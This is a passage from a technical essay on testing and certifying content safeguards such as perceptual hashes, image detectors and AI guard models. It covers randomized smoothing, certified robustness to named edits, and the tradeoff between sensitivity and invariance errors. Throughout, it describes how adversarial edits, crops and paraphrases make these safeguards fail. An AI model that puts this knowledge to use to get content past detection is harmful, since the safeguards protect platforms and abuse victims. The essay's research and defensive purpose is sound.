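*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the guarantee into the hash while training it. The paper describes neural networks trained to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ. During training, a program called a verifier calculated how far a fingerprint could move if every colour value changed by up to a set amount. The verifier tracked the range of possible values through every layer of the network. For example, if a value is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network doubles it, the result must be between 0.8 and 1.2. Training penalised the network when the final range was too wide.

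With the version based on PhotoDNA, every test photograph had a certificate that no change of up to 8 grey levels per value could prevent a match. With a network trained in the usual way, by attacking it and correcting its mistakes, only 0.01% did. The PhotoDNA version's guarantee covers brightening the whole picture by 8 levels, whereas DualShield's doesn't cover brightening it by even one. The 8-level guarantee also works better for the bleach warning, because erasing black letters from a white strip changes those pixels by far more than 8 levels and so falls outside the guarantee.

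The pictures were only 64 × 64 pixels, but that may matter less than it seems, because if software shrinks a large picture by averaging blocks of pixels, a change of at most 8 levels in the original stays within 8 levels in the small version. The verifier could calculate the guarantee against false matches only for a small network trained on handwritten digits, where it covered about 95% of the images.

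This certificate doesn't cover crops or rotations either. Yang and colleagues instead trained the network on a list of random edits, including rotations, crops, flips, colour changes and compression. It did well in ordinary tests. Averaged over 16 kinds of edit, the probability that an edited copy scored closer to its original than a different picture did was about 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ. But they acknowledge that a predefined set of transformations is "inherently limited".

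A certificate also doesn't show that a verdict is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that even a classifier that always returns the same answer gets a certificate for every input. DualShield's tests include nearly the same case. With DualShield, the PDQ-based version of CertPHash resisted every attack and had the maximum certified radius, but it matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures in the test, as it had without DualShield. This may be because Yang and colleagues had trained their PDQ version on handwritten digits, while the later test used photographs. Any rule that requires a certificate against misses should therefore also require the false-match rate.

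Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Proofs for named edits

Proofs can also work directly with a list. If an entry names an operation and a range of settings, such as rotation by up to 30 degrees, a proof can cover every setting in the range. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) did this by randomising the setting instead of the pixels.

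Brightness shows why this helps. Suppose the software makes copies of a picture, brightens or darkens each by a random amount and takes a vote. If someone has brightened the picture by 30 levels, the random amounts are centred on 30 instead of 0. The earlier formula still applies, but to one number instead of hundreds of thousands. With a standard deviation of 25 levels and 88.5% agreement, the guarantee covers any uniform change of up to 30 levels. In a 512 × 512 picture, a 30-level change is a distance of more than 100, hundreds of times DualShield's radius.

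The method depends on being able to combine two steps into one. Brightening by 10 levels and then 20 is the same as brightening by 30, and two Gaussian blurs make one stronger blur. Rotation almost works this way, but the software must estimate values between the original pixels at each turn, so turning a picture by 10 degrees and then 20 gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30. Li and colleagues therefore checked hundreds of closely spaced angles and calculated how much the picture could differ between neighbouring ones. They then covered that difference with the ordinary pixel-noise certificate, whose small radius is useful here because the differences are small too.

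The researchers tested 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier was guaranteed to label correctly across the whole range. The last column shows the share that it still labelled correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, so the true figure is between the two.

| Edit | Range | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
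| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30° and ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | squared radius up to 10, 10 pixels, ±20% each | 32.8% | 47.4% |

An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of the unedited pictures correctly, so the guarantee for brightness lowers accuracy only a little. An attacker who could change only the brightness reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 18.4%. The benefit is less clear for rotation, because the ordinary network still labelled 37.0% correctly under attack, almost the same as the certified one, though with no guarantee that a better attack wouldn't reduce its accuracy further.

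These results are the strongest argument for a fixed list, because they turn an entry such as "brightness" into a guarantee that anyone can check. But the guarantee applies to a specific formula for changing brightness. Li and colleagues certified brightness changes without the clipping that occurs when bright areas reach white. A photo app does clip bright areas, and its brightness slider may also lighten shadows more than highlights. A regulator who wanted a certificate for "brightness" would have to specify the formula as well as the range.

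Later researchers have made the proofs faster and extended them to more edits. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, which calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the angle varies, then tracks those ranges through the network, much as CertPHash's verifier does. Because it doesn't use random voting, its result is certain, whereas a vote gives only 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, it certified 65% of 100 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, in about two seconds each. An older tool certified the same share but took 40 minutes per picture. On TinyImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied, Super-DeepG certified only 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

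*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of proof to camera movement, assuming that the camera is looking at something flat, such as a road sign or a runway. A computer screen is also flat, so the same geometry describes filming a screen from an angle, which is on the European Code's list. That geometry wouldn't cover the glare, wavy patterns or compression that usually come with a filmed screen.

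According to *GSmooth* (2022), earlier smoothing methods handled only simple transformations that are easy to analyse mathematically. A paraphrase, or a picture redrawn by a diffusion model, is much harder to describe with a few adjustable numbers.

### What happens when edits combine

A certificate for rotation covers rotated versions of the original picture, and a certificate for brightness covers brighter and darker versions of it. Even together, they don't cover a picture that someone has rotated and then brightened.

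Researchers therefore have to prove robustness to each combination separately. Adding brightness changes to rotation reduced Li and colleagues' certified accuracy only from 30.4% to 26.8%, partly because brightness is easy to handle. Combining four edits reduced accuracy more. The classifier's certified accuracy was at least 50% for strong blur, for large shifts, and for large changes of brightness and contrast, but 32.8% for much milder versions of all four together.

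Certifying combinations of individually difficult edits also takes much more computing. Li and colleagues checked 556 angles to certify rotation on CIFAR-10. If scaling needed as many steps, certifying the two together by the same method would require checking about 309,000 combinations, and a third such edit would raise the total to 172 million. Each check needs its own set of noisy copies. Since then, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) has handled several geometric changes that affect different objects in one scene. But the European Code's list allows far more combinations than these, and nobody has proofs for most of its individual operations yet.

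Most of this work also concerns classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. It could be more useful for hash matching, because the platform knows in advance which pictures it wants to find. A platform that kept the originals could calculate how far someone could rotate each one before the match failed, and give extra attention to those whose matches fail after small rotations. *Double Down on Defense* leaves certificates for such edits to future work.

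### Taking the directions from data

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) try to do without a list in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. For each picture, their method finds the 500 most similar pictures in the training data and measures how they differ from one another. It then adds more noise in the directions where they differ a lot and little or none elsewhere. The certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

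The researchers tested 100 photographs of celebrities with a classifier that detects smiles. At a noise setting of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with the new method and 45% with ordinary smoothing. These figures are hard to compare because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. The new certificate also covers at most 500 of the many thousands of directions in which a photograph can change. Almost any real edit would move the picture at least slightly in some other direction, so the certificate would no longer apply.

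The guarantee also assumes that the software keeps using the noise pattern it calculated for the original picture. In practice, a platform that received only the altered picture would find different neighbours for it and calculate a different pattern. Niazi and colleagues state this assumption and cite earlier work showing that noise which varies with the input can invalidate a certificate.

Common variations also aren't always harmless. The neighbours of a smiling face may include faces that aren't smiling, so the classifier could be required to give the same answer whether or not a face is smiling. The paper's own example of a meaningful variation is a lesion on an X-ray that is slightly larger or smaller. That might not affect whether the X-ray shows a lesion, but it could easily affect whether the patient needs treatment. Someone still has to decide which of the variations found in the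 data should not change the verdict.

### Measures that learn from people's judgements

Learned perceptual distances are meant to base that decision on human judgement. Researchers typically show volunteers a picture and two altered versions, and ask which version is more like the original. They then train a measure to pick the same version as most of the volunteers. LPIPS, one of the best known, compares how a neural network responds to two pictures instead of comparing their pixels. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), these learned measures correlate better with human judgement than norm distances do.

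Volunteers disagree with one another, which limits how well any measure can score. If 75% of them choose the first of two versions, a measure that makes the same choice still disagrees with the other 25%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough to define what a safeguard should ignore. Choosing the closer of two versions doesn't show whether either is close enough, so the designer still has to set a threshold. The volunteers also judge appearance. If one version of the bleach photograph lacks the word "not" and the other is noticeably darker, most people would probably say that the first looks more like the original, but a moderator should prefer the second because it keeps the original meaning.

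Learned distances are still useful for limiting how strong the edits on a list can be. A limit based on LPIPS could allow a visible but harmless brightening while excluding heavy grain, even if both edited images are the same pixel distance from the original. In 2020, researchers trained a classifier against attacks limited by LPIPS, and it also resisted kinds of attack that were absent from its training.

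But these measures are neural networks, and attackers can search for their mistakes. *LipSim* (2023) showed that leading measures, including DreamSim, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. It proposed a replacement built from a network whose output never changes by more than its input does. This limit gives a certificate of robustness, but the certificate again depends on pixel distance, under which a modest brightening can count as a bigger change than deleting a word from the image. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

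### AI models as judges

An AI model that can read a policy can assess whether two versions deserve the same verdict under particular rules, which a perceptual distance can't do. It could detect that the missing "not" matters for a medical rule but not for a rule about nudity. It also works for text, which has no natural equivalent of brightness or pixel distance.

How far to trust a language model's judgment of whether two texts mean the same thing depends on the model and the task. The small language model that Pinneri and Louizos used to filter paraphrases often accepted sentences that differed in meaning, according to a comparison with human ratings. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes changed its verdict when Weng, Feng and Xie repeated the same prompt. A judge that inconsistent can't settle whether another model's verdict should have changed, unless the tester asks it several times and discards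 the cases where its answers differ.

AI judges can also fail in the same ways as the safeguards they assess. The guard models that changed their verdicts when someone added a Wikipedia passage were AI models applying a policy, as judges are. If the judge and the safeguard come from the same model family, they may make the same mistake on the same input, and the test will record that mistake as a success.

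A test can be misleading even with an accurate judge, because real failures may be rare. Suppose a tester generates 10,000 paraphrases. The correct verdict stays the same for 9,500 of them and changes for the other 500. A guard model wrongly changes its verdict on 50 of the 9,500 and rightly changes it on 400 of the 500. An AI judge then keeps all of the 9,500 and removes 90% of the 500, including 360 of the 400 that the guard got right. The test will report 90 failures, but the guard was right in 40 of them.

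People could check those 90 cases in a few hours, so a strong AI judge backed by human reviewers is a practical way to build a test. But the reviewers would see only the paraphrases on which the verdict changed. The guard also kept its old verdict on 100 paraphrases where the verdict should have changed. The judge would discard about 90 of those, and the test would count the other ten as passes.

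## Could any list be complete?

Most robustness tests look for verdicts that change when they shouldn't. They rarely check for the opposite error, such as a guard model failing to react when the word "not" is deleted. This error limits how far a list of harmless edits can be extended, because each new entry is another kind of edit for the safeguard to ignore, and sometimes an edit of that kind will matter.

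### Two kinds of error

A safeguard makes a sensitivity error if its verdict changes when the oracle's doesn't, and an invariance error if its verdict stays the same when the oracle's changes.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to invariance errors with an image classifier that can run backwards. The network converts a picture into a long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to choose among 1,000 categories and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one picture with the leftover numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same category probabilities as the first. The researchers found similar failures in an ordinary network.

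A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), argued that protecting a classifier against sensitivity errors can cause invariance errors. One of its examples is a classifier that turns each pixel of a handwritten digit black or white before classifying it. This removes most small changes in brightness, so the classifier becomes very robust. But it also removes faint pen strokes, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to one they read as a 1.

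### Why a distance limit forces a choice

The 2019 paper includes a photograph of a tennis ball and two altered versions. One has a strawberry in place of the ball and is a distance of 23.2 from the original. The other has a nearly invisible change spread over the whole picture and is 24.3 from the original.

Suppose a designer requires the classifier to ignore every change up to some limit. A limit of 20 covers neither change, so the classifier may fail on the nearly invisible one. A limit of 25 covers both, so the classifier has to label the strawberry a tennis ball. No limit covers the harmless change without also covering the harmful one.

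Tramèr and colleagues generalized this argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label. If some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), the distance measure is misaligned with the oracle, which assigns the correct labels. A classifier that ignores only changes smaller than ε*(x) isn't protected against that harmless change. Raising the limit above ε*(x) guarantees an invariance error, because the classifier then ignores a change that alters the correct label. The problem affects any collection of pictures with small objects, because covering or replacing a small object changes few pixels.

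The argument doesn't rule out a classifier that gets both versions right. People do, and a network might learn to. But the designer can't ensure this just by choosing a distance limit. A single limit for all pictures is even harder to set, because ε*(x) varies between pictures.

### The digit experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image collection for which researchers had built classifiers that resisted large changes. For each test digit, their program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find the closest match. It then altered the test digit to look as much like that match as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

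Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The limits per pixel are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Changes allowed | Method | Share with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels (26 on average) | automated | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | automated | 37% |
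| Up to 0.4 per pixel | by hand | 88% |

Another team had published a classifier certified to keep the original label on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, it kept the original label 96 times but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). People saw a new digit in 37 of the 100, so the classifier must have kept the old label on at least 33 of those. On the hand-made examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but the label it guaranteed could be wrong for the changed image.

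The paper also compares robust classifiers with an ordinary one. On the altered digits that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, the ordinary classifier gave the new label 51% of the time, and a classifier designed to resist such changes did so 8% of the time. This gap may depend on the choice of ordinary classifier, since the one in the 2019 paper got every per-pixel example wrong. Better evidence comes from a series of classifiers with the same design, trained to withstand progressively larger changes. Their agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

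Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal the problem because shortcuts work well on MNIST, whose digits are centred and tidy, with few ambiguous shapes. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after large changes to individual pixels. A classifier that relies on such shortcuts can pass both accuracy and robustness tests.

### Larger networks and newer models

A change of 0.4 per pixel is about 100 of the 255 steps between black and white, far more than most robustness research allows. But later studies found that much smaller changes can also alter what people see.

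Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested networks on attacked versions of CIFAR-10's tiny colour photographs. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps, the same limit as in CertPHash's certificates, though CertPHash's pictures had four times as many pixels. The best network labelled 74% of 10,000 attacked pictures correctly, a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 then looked at the 2,629 pictures it got wrong, and the researchers concluded that 727 no longer fitted their original labels.

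In 39% of those 727 cases, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer, because the attack had made the picture look like something else. The benchmark counted these answers as sensitivity errors, so training the network to pass would have taught it to make invariance errors. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full benchmark. The panel was small and possibly biased, with three raters from the research team, but the estimate was close to the ceiling the team had separately predicted from the networks' results.

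In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a larger test on full-size photographs. They used a network trained to resist attacks to find changes of about 20 steps per colour value. Online volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal, and when the researchers aimed for a particular animal, the volunteers chose it 60% of the time. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. A distance limit that is safe for most changes can therefore still allow some that make people see a different animal.

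Language models make invariance errors too. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) gave six leading models of mid-2025 50 programming problems with key words reversed, such as "max" changed to "min". It ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had probably ignored the reversal. Only 54% of the programs failed. Even that may overstate how often the models noticed the reversal, because they also failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. Hiding the original function names, which had misled the models, raised the typical failure rate to about 66%.

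The same kind of model can also be too sensitive. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that rewording benchmark questions with different vocabulary lowered the scores of nearly all the language models it tested. On one of the three benchmarks, larger models' scores fell more. A model that makes both kinds of error can improve on both, so a gain on one doesn't always require an equal loss on the other.

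### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

A better measure of distance might seem to avoid the trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if it always puts inputs with the same label nearer than inputs with different ones. If O(x) is the oracle's label for x, this means that whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Their Lemma 4 states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof converts each into the other.

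1. Start with an aligned distance and choose one correctly labelled example of each digit, a₀ to a₉. To classify a new image, measure its distance to all ten and take the label of the nearest. If the image is a 3, then a₃ has the same label and the other nine don't, so a₃ must be the nearest. The same reasoning applies to every digit, so this method never makes a mistake.
2. Start with a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are then always nearer than inputs with different labels, so the distance is aligned.

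A guard model has only two labels, so the first step would need just one safe text and one unsafe text. Any other text would get the label of whichever one it is nearer to.

The lemma proves that nobody can build a perfect distance without also solving the original classification problem, but it doesn't rule out a good one. The definition of a perfect distance is very demanding, since every 3, however badly written, must be nearer to every other 3 than to any 5. A distance that worked for lightly edited copies of most pictures wouldn't meet this definition but would still be useful.

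### The same argument applied to lists

Tramèr and colleagues prove the lemma for distances, but similar reasoning applies to lists of edits. Let R(x) be everything that someone can produce from x by applying listed edits, in any order and any number of times. The list is sound if everything in R(x) deserves the same verdict as x, and complete if R(x) contains everything that deserves that verdict.

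Suppose a list is both sound and complete, and take one safe text a and one unsafe text b. Every other text belongs to exactly one of R(a) and R(b), so the list determines the verdict on every possible text, including those nobody has read. Working out which set a text belongs to might take an impossibly long search, but whoever wrote the list would have had to get every case right.

Someone with a perfect judge could write a complete and sound list with a single entry, "replace the content with anything that deserves the same verdict", but using the list would require the judge. "Paraphrase" has a milder form of the same problem, because using it requires some judgment about whether two texts mean the same thing.

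It is more realistic for a list of edits to cover all the harmless versions of one item that somebody has already judged, such as the charity's photograph of bleach, than to connect every safe text with every other, which nobody expects. The list would have to determine whether each altered version of the photograph still deserves the original verdict. That is a smaller task than judging all pictures, but it includes some of the hardest cases.

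Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, collected 1,510 pairs of nearly identical pictures. In each pair, one picture broke a written policy and the other complied. The most accurate of eight AI models judged 73% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. All eight scored 0.2 to 5 points lower than on ordinary pictures from the same source. Their most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

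The trade-off between the two errors also occurs with lists. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained language models to ignore substitutions from a list of synonyms. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. For the model BERT, the training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But it raised the success rate of attacks that replaced a word with its opposite from 56% to 63%, where success meant that the model's answer stayed the same. In a related task, a model still treated two questions as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

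Some of the listed synonyms may have changed the meaning. This happened in *TCAB* (2022), a collection of automated attacks on text classifiers, where one attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

### Small edits add up

Cropping a picture seven times, keeping 90% of the remaining area each time, leaves about 48% of the original. A list that allows such a crop without limiting repetition therefore allows someone to remove half the picture, including whatever that half showed.

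If the seven crops together change the verdict, at least one step in the sequence must have changed it. The list entry for cropping was therefore never sound. The first crop left the verdict unchanged, but cropping one of the intermediate pictures changed it, and a tester who crops only originals would miss that.

When a panel of people serves as the oracle, the harmful step can be hard to find. Suppose 95% of the panel would give the original verdict on the full picture, and each crop reduces that share by five percentage points. No single crop makes much difference, but after seven the share is 60%, below the 70% that Tramèr and colleagues required for a label.

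Words can drift in the same way. One of Ismailov and Asanova's programming problems defined a segment as a run of "non-space characters". An AI model replaced "characters" with increasingly specialised terms: "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes", which are units of meaning such as "un-" and "happy". Some neighbouring terms in this sequence are close in meaning. Counting units of meaning is a different task from counting runs of characters, but all six models went on solving the original problem.

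One remedy is to limit total cropping, for example by requiring that at least 80% of the original area remains. This works in a laboratory, where the tester has the original image, but a deployed safeguard often doesn't have it. An AI-image detector receives only the uploaded file, and a PDQ fingerprint doesn't record the original picture's size. Signed metadata could store the original dimensions, but taking a screenshot removes it. Even with separate limits on cropping, rotation and compression, someone could apply all three up to their limits.

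Crops cause another difficulty because they can't be undone. If A deserves the same verdict as B, then B deserves the same verdict as A. But once someone crops a photograph to its left half, no further crop can recover the full photograph or produce the right half, even if all three images deserve the same verdict. A list of crops therefore can't describe "same verdict" exactly.

Adding the reverse of cropping to the list would make the relation symmetric, but it would also make the list useless. Reversing a crop means adding material around the edges, and the list can't specify what that material should be. If two pictures both contain a small patch of plain white, someone could turn the first into the second using only listed edits, by cropping it down to the patch and then adding the second picture's surroundings. A holiday photograph and an abuse image that both contained such a patch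 would therefore count as equivalent.

Copy detection researchers avoid this by asking whether two files come from a common source. That relation is symmetric, and it holds between the left and right halves of a photograph. But the halves may share nothing except their origin, so a moderator may need to treat them differently.

### One edit, different purposes

Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 paper defines a change as "semantic" if it alters the oracle's answer and as "nuisance" if it doesn't. The definition doesn't depend on the edit's type or size. The same change can be nuisance under one oracle and semantic under another. For example, cropping off the bleach warning left the picture's origin unchanged but altered the verdict under a medical rule.

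No list can be both sound and complete for two purposes that disagree about even one pair of items. Suppose an origin check should treat two items alike, but a medical rule should treat them differently. A list that is complete for the origin check must connect the two items, which makes it unsound for the medical rule. A shared list can still be sound if it keeps only the edits that are harmless for every purpose, but it shrinks as purposes are added. If one of those purposes is to tell a court whether anyone has altered a file at all, no edit is harmless and the list is empty.

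For safety verdicts, the purposes are often too numerous or changeable for separate lists to solve this, because the verdict can depend on what someone is asking. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built a benchmark from inputs that are harmless separately but can be dangerous together. For example, when the picture shows a railing at the edge of a cliff, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe, but "Can I stand beyond the railing?" isn't.

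The benchmark also has 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small region, typically less than 3% of the image. In one pair, a traffic light turns red. The change matters to someone asking whether they can cross the road, but not to someone asking what kind of tree is beside it. A list for this safeguard would need a separate version for each question.

Three AI models could identify the relevant detail in both pictures for 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but gave the correct safety verdicts for only 15 to 28. Most failures therefore happened after the model had identified the detail. A more sensitive comparison of the pictures would not have been enough, because the model also had to determine why the difference mattered for the request.

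### What an incomplete list can do

These arguments are much stronger against a complete list than against a sound one. A short list can be sound for a particular purpose if it names each operation precisely, limits its strength and restricts combinations. Any change of verdict under a listed edit is then an error. Meta's detector failed on 22 of 40 cropped pictures from its own generator, and we can recognise that as a fault without listing every other harmless edit. A published list also lets outsiders give every company the same test, which is difficult with a panel of judges who may disagree or change their minds.

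Tramèr and colleagues relied on such a list themselves. To create their altered digits, they assumed that people would still recognise a digit rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels or resized by up to 50%. They then checked the results with people and discarded any digits that were no longer recognisable. Regulators could likewise list the edits that are usually harmless and have people check a sample of the results.

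Lists are most useful for narrow tasks whose correct answers don't depend on context. A known image of child abuse should still be flagged after someone compresses it, resizes it or saves it in another format, whatever caption they add. Engineers can make these copies themselves, so they know which files should match without asking a panel. They can also design a matcher to tolerate a particular edit, as PDQ tolerates compression. Such a list can help with the copies people commonly make even if it doesn't cover every possible one.

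Training on listed edits may even reduce both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified problem in which one feature determines the correct label and a second tends to accompany it. The second feature matches the label almost every time in cleaned-up training data, but only slightly more than half the time in the wider world. It also has larger values, so small changes to the input are less likely to reverse it. A classifier trained to resist large changes will therefore learn to rely on the wrong feature. If the developers know that the second feature is irrelevant, they can randomise it during training, so that the classifier has to use the first.

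The researchers also trained classifiers on real digits with randomised positions and angles. These classifiers agreed with people on the altered digits more often than classifiers trained only to resist pixel changes. But those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier, and the researchers conclude that the method is "not currently sufficient" to prevent both kinds of error.

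Another approach is to add edits that should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to treat versions with synonyms as similar to the original and versions with opposites as different. Opposite-word attacks then succeeded 34% of the time, down from 57% with ordinary training, and synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time, down from 37%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences stayed at about 84%. Training on synonyms alone lowered the success rate of synonym attacks further, to 11%, so some of the trade-off remained.

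Developers of guard models now use similar pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on pairs of texts that differ by minimal edits. The pairs cover every subcategory of harm in the model's policy. Helbling and colleagues found that their paired pictures helped small image classifiers learn when few examples were available.

Making these pairs still takes human judgement. Helbling and colleagues started with unsafe pictures that already had written explanations of what was wrong with them. One AI model wrote instructions for removing the problem, and another edited the pictures. An automatic check rejected 72% of the results, and the researchers rejected 23% of those that passed. They couldn't tell from the instruction alone whether an edit had made the picture safe.
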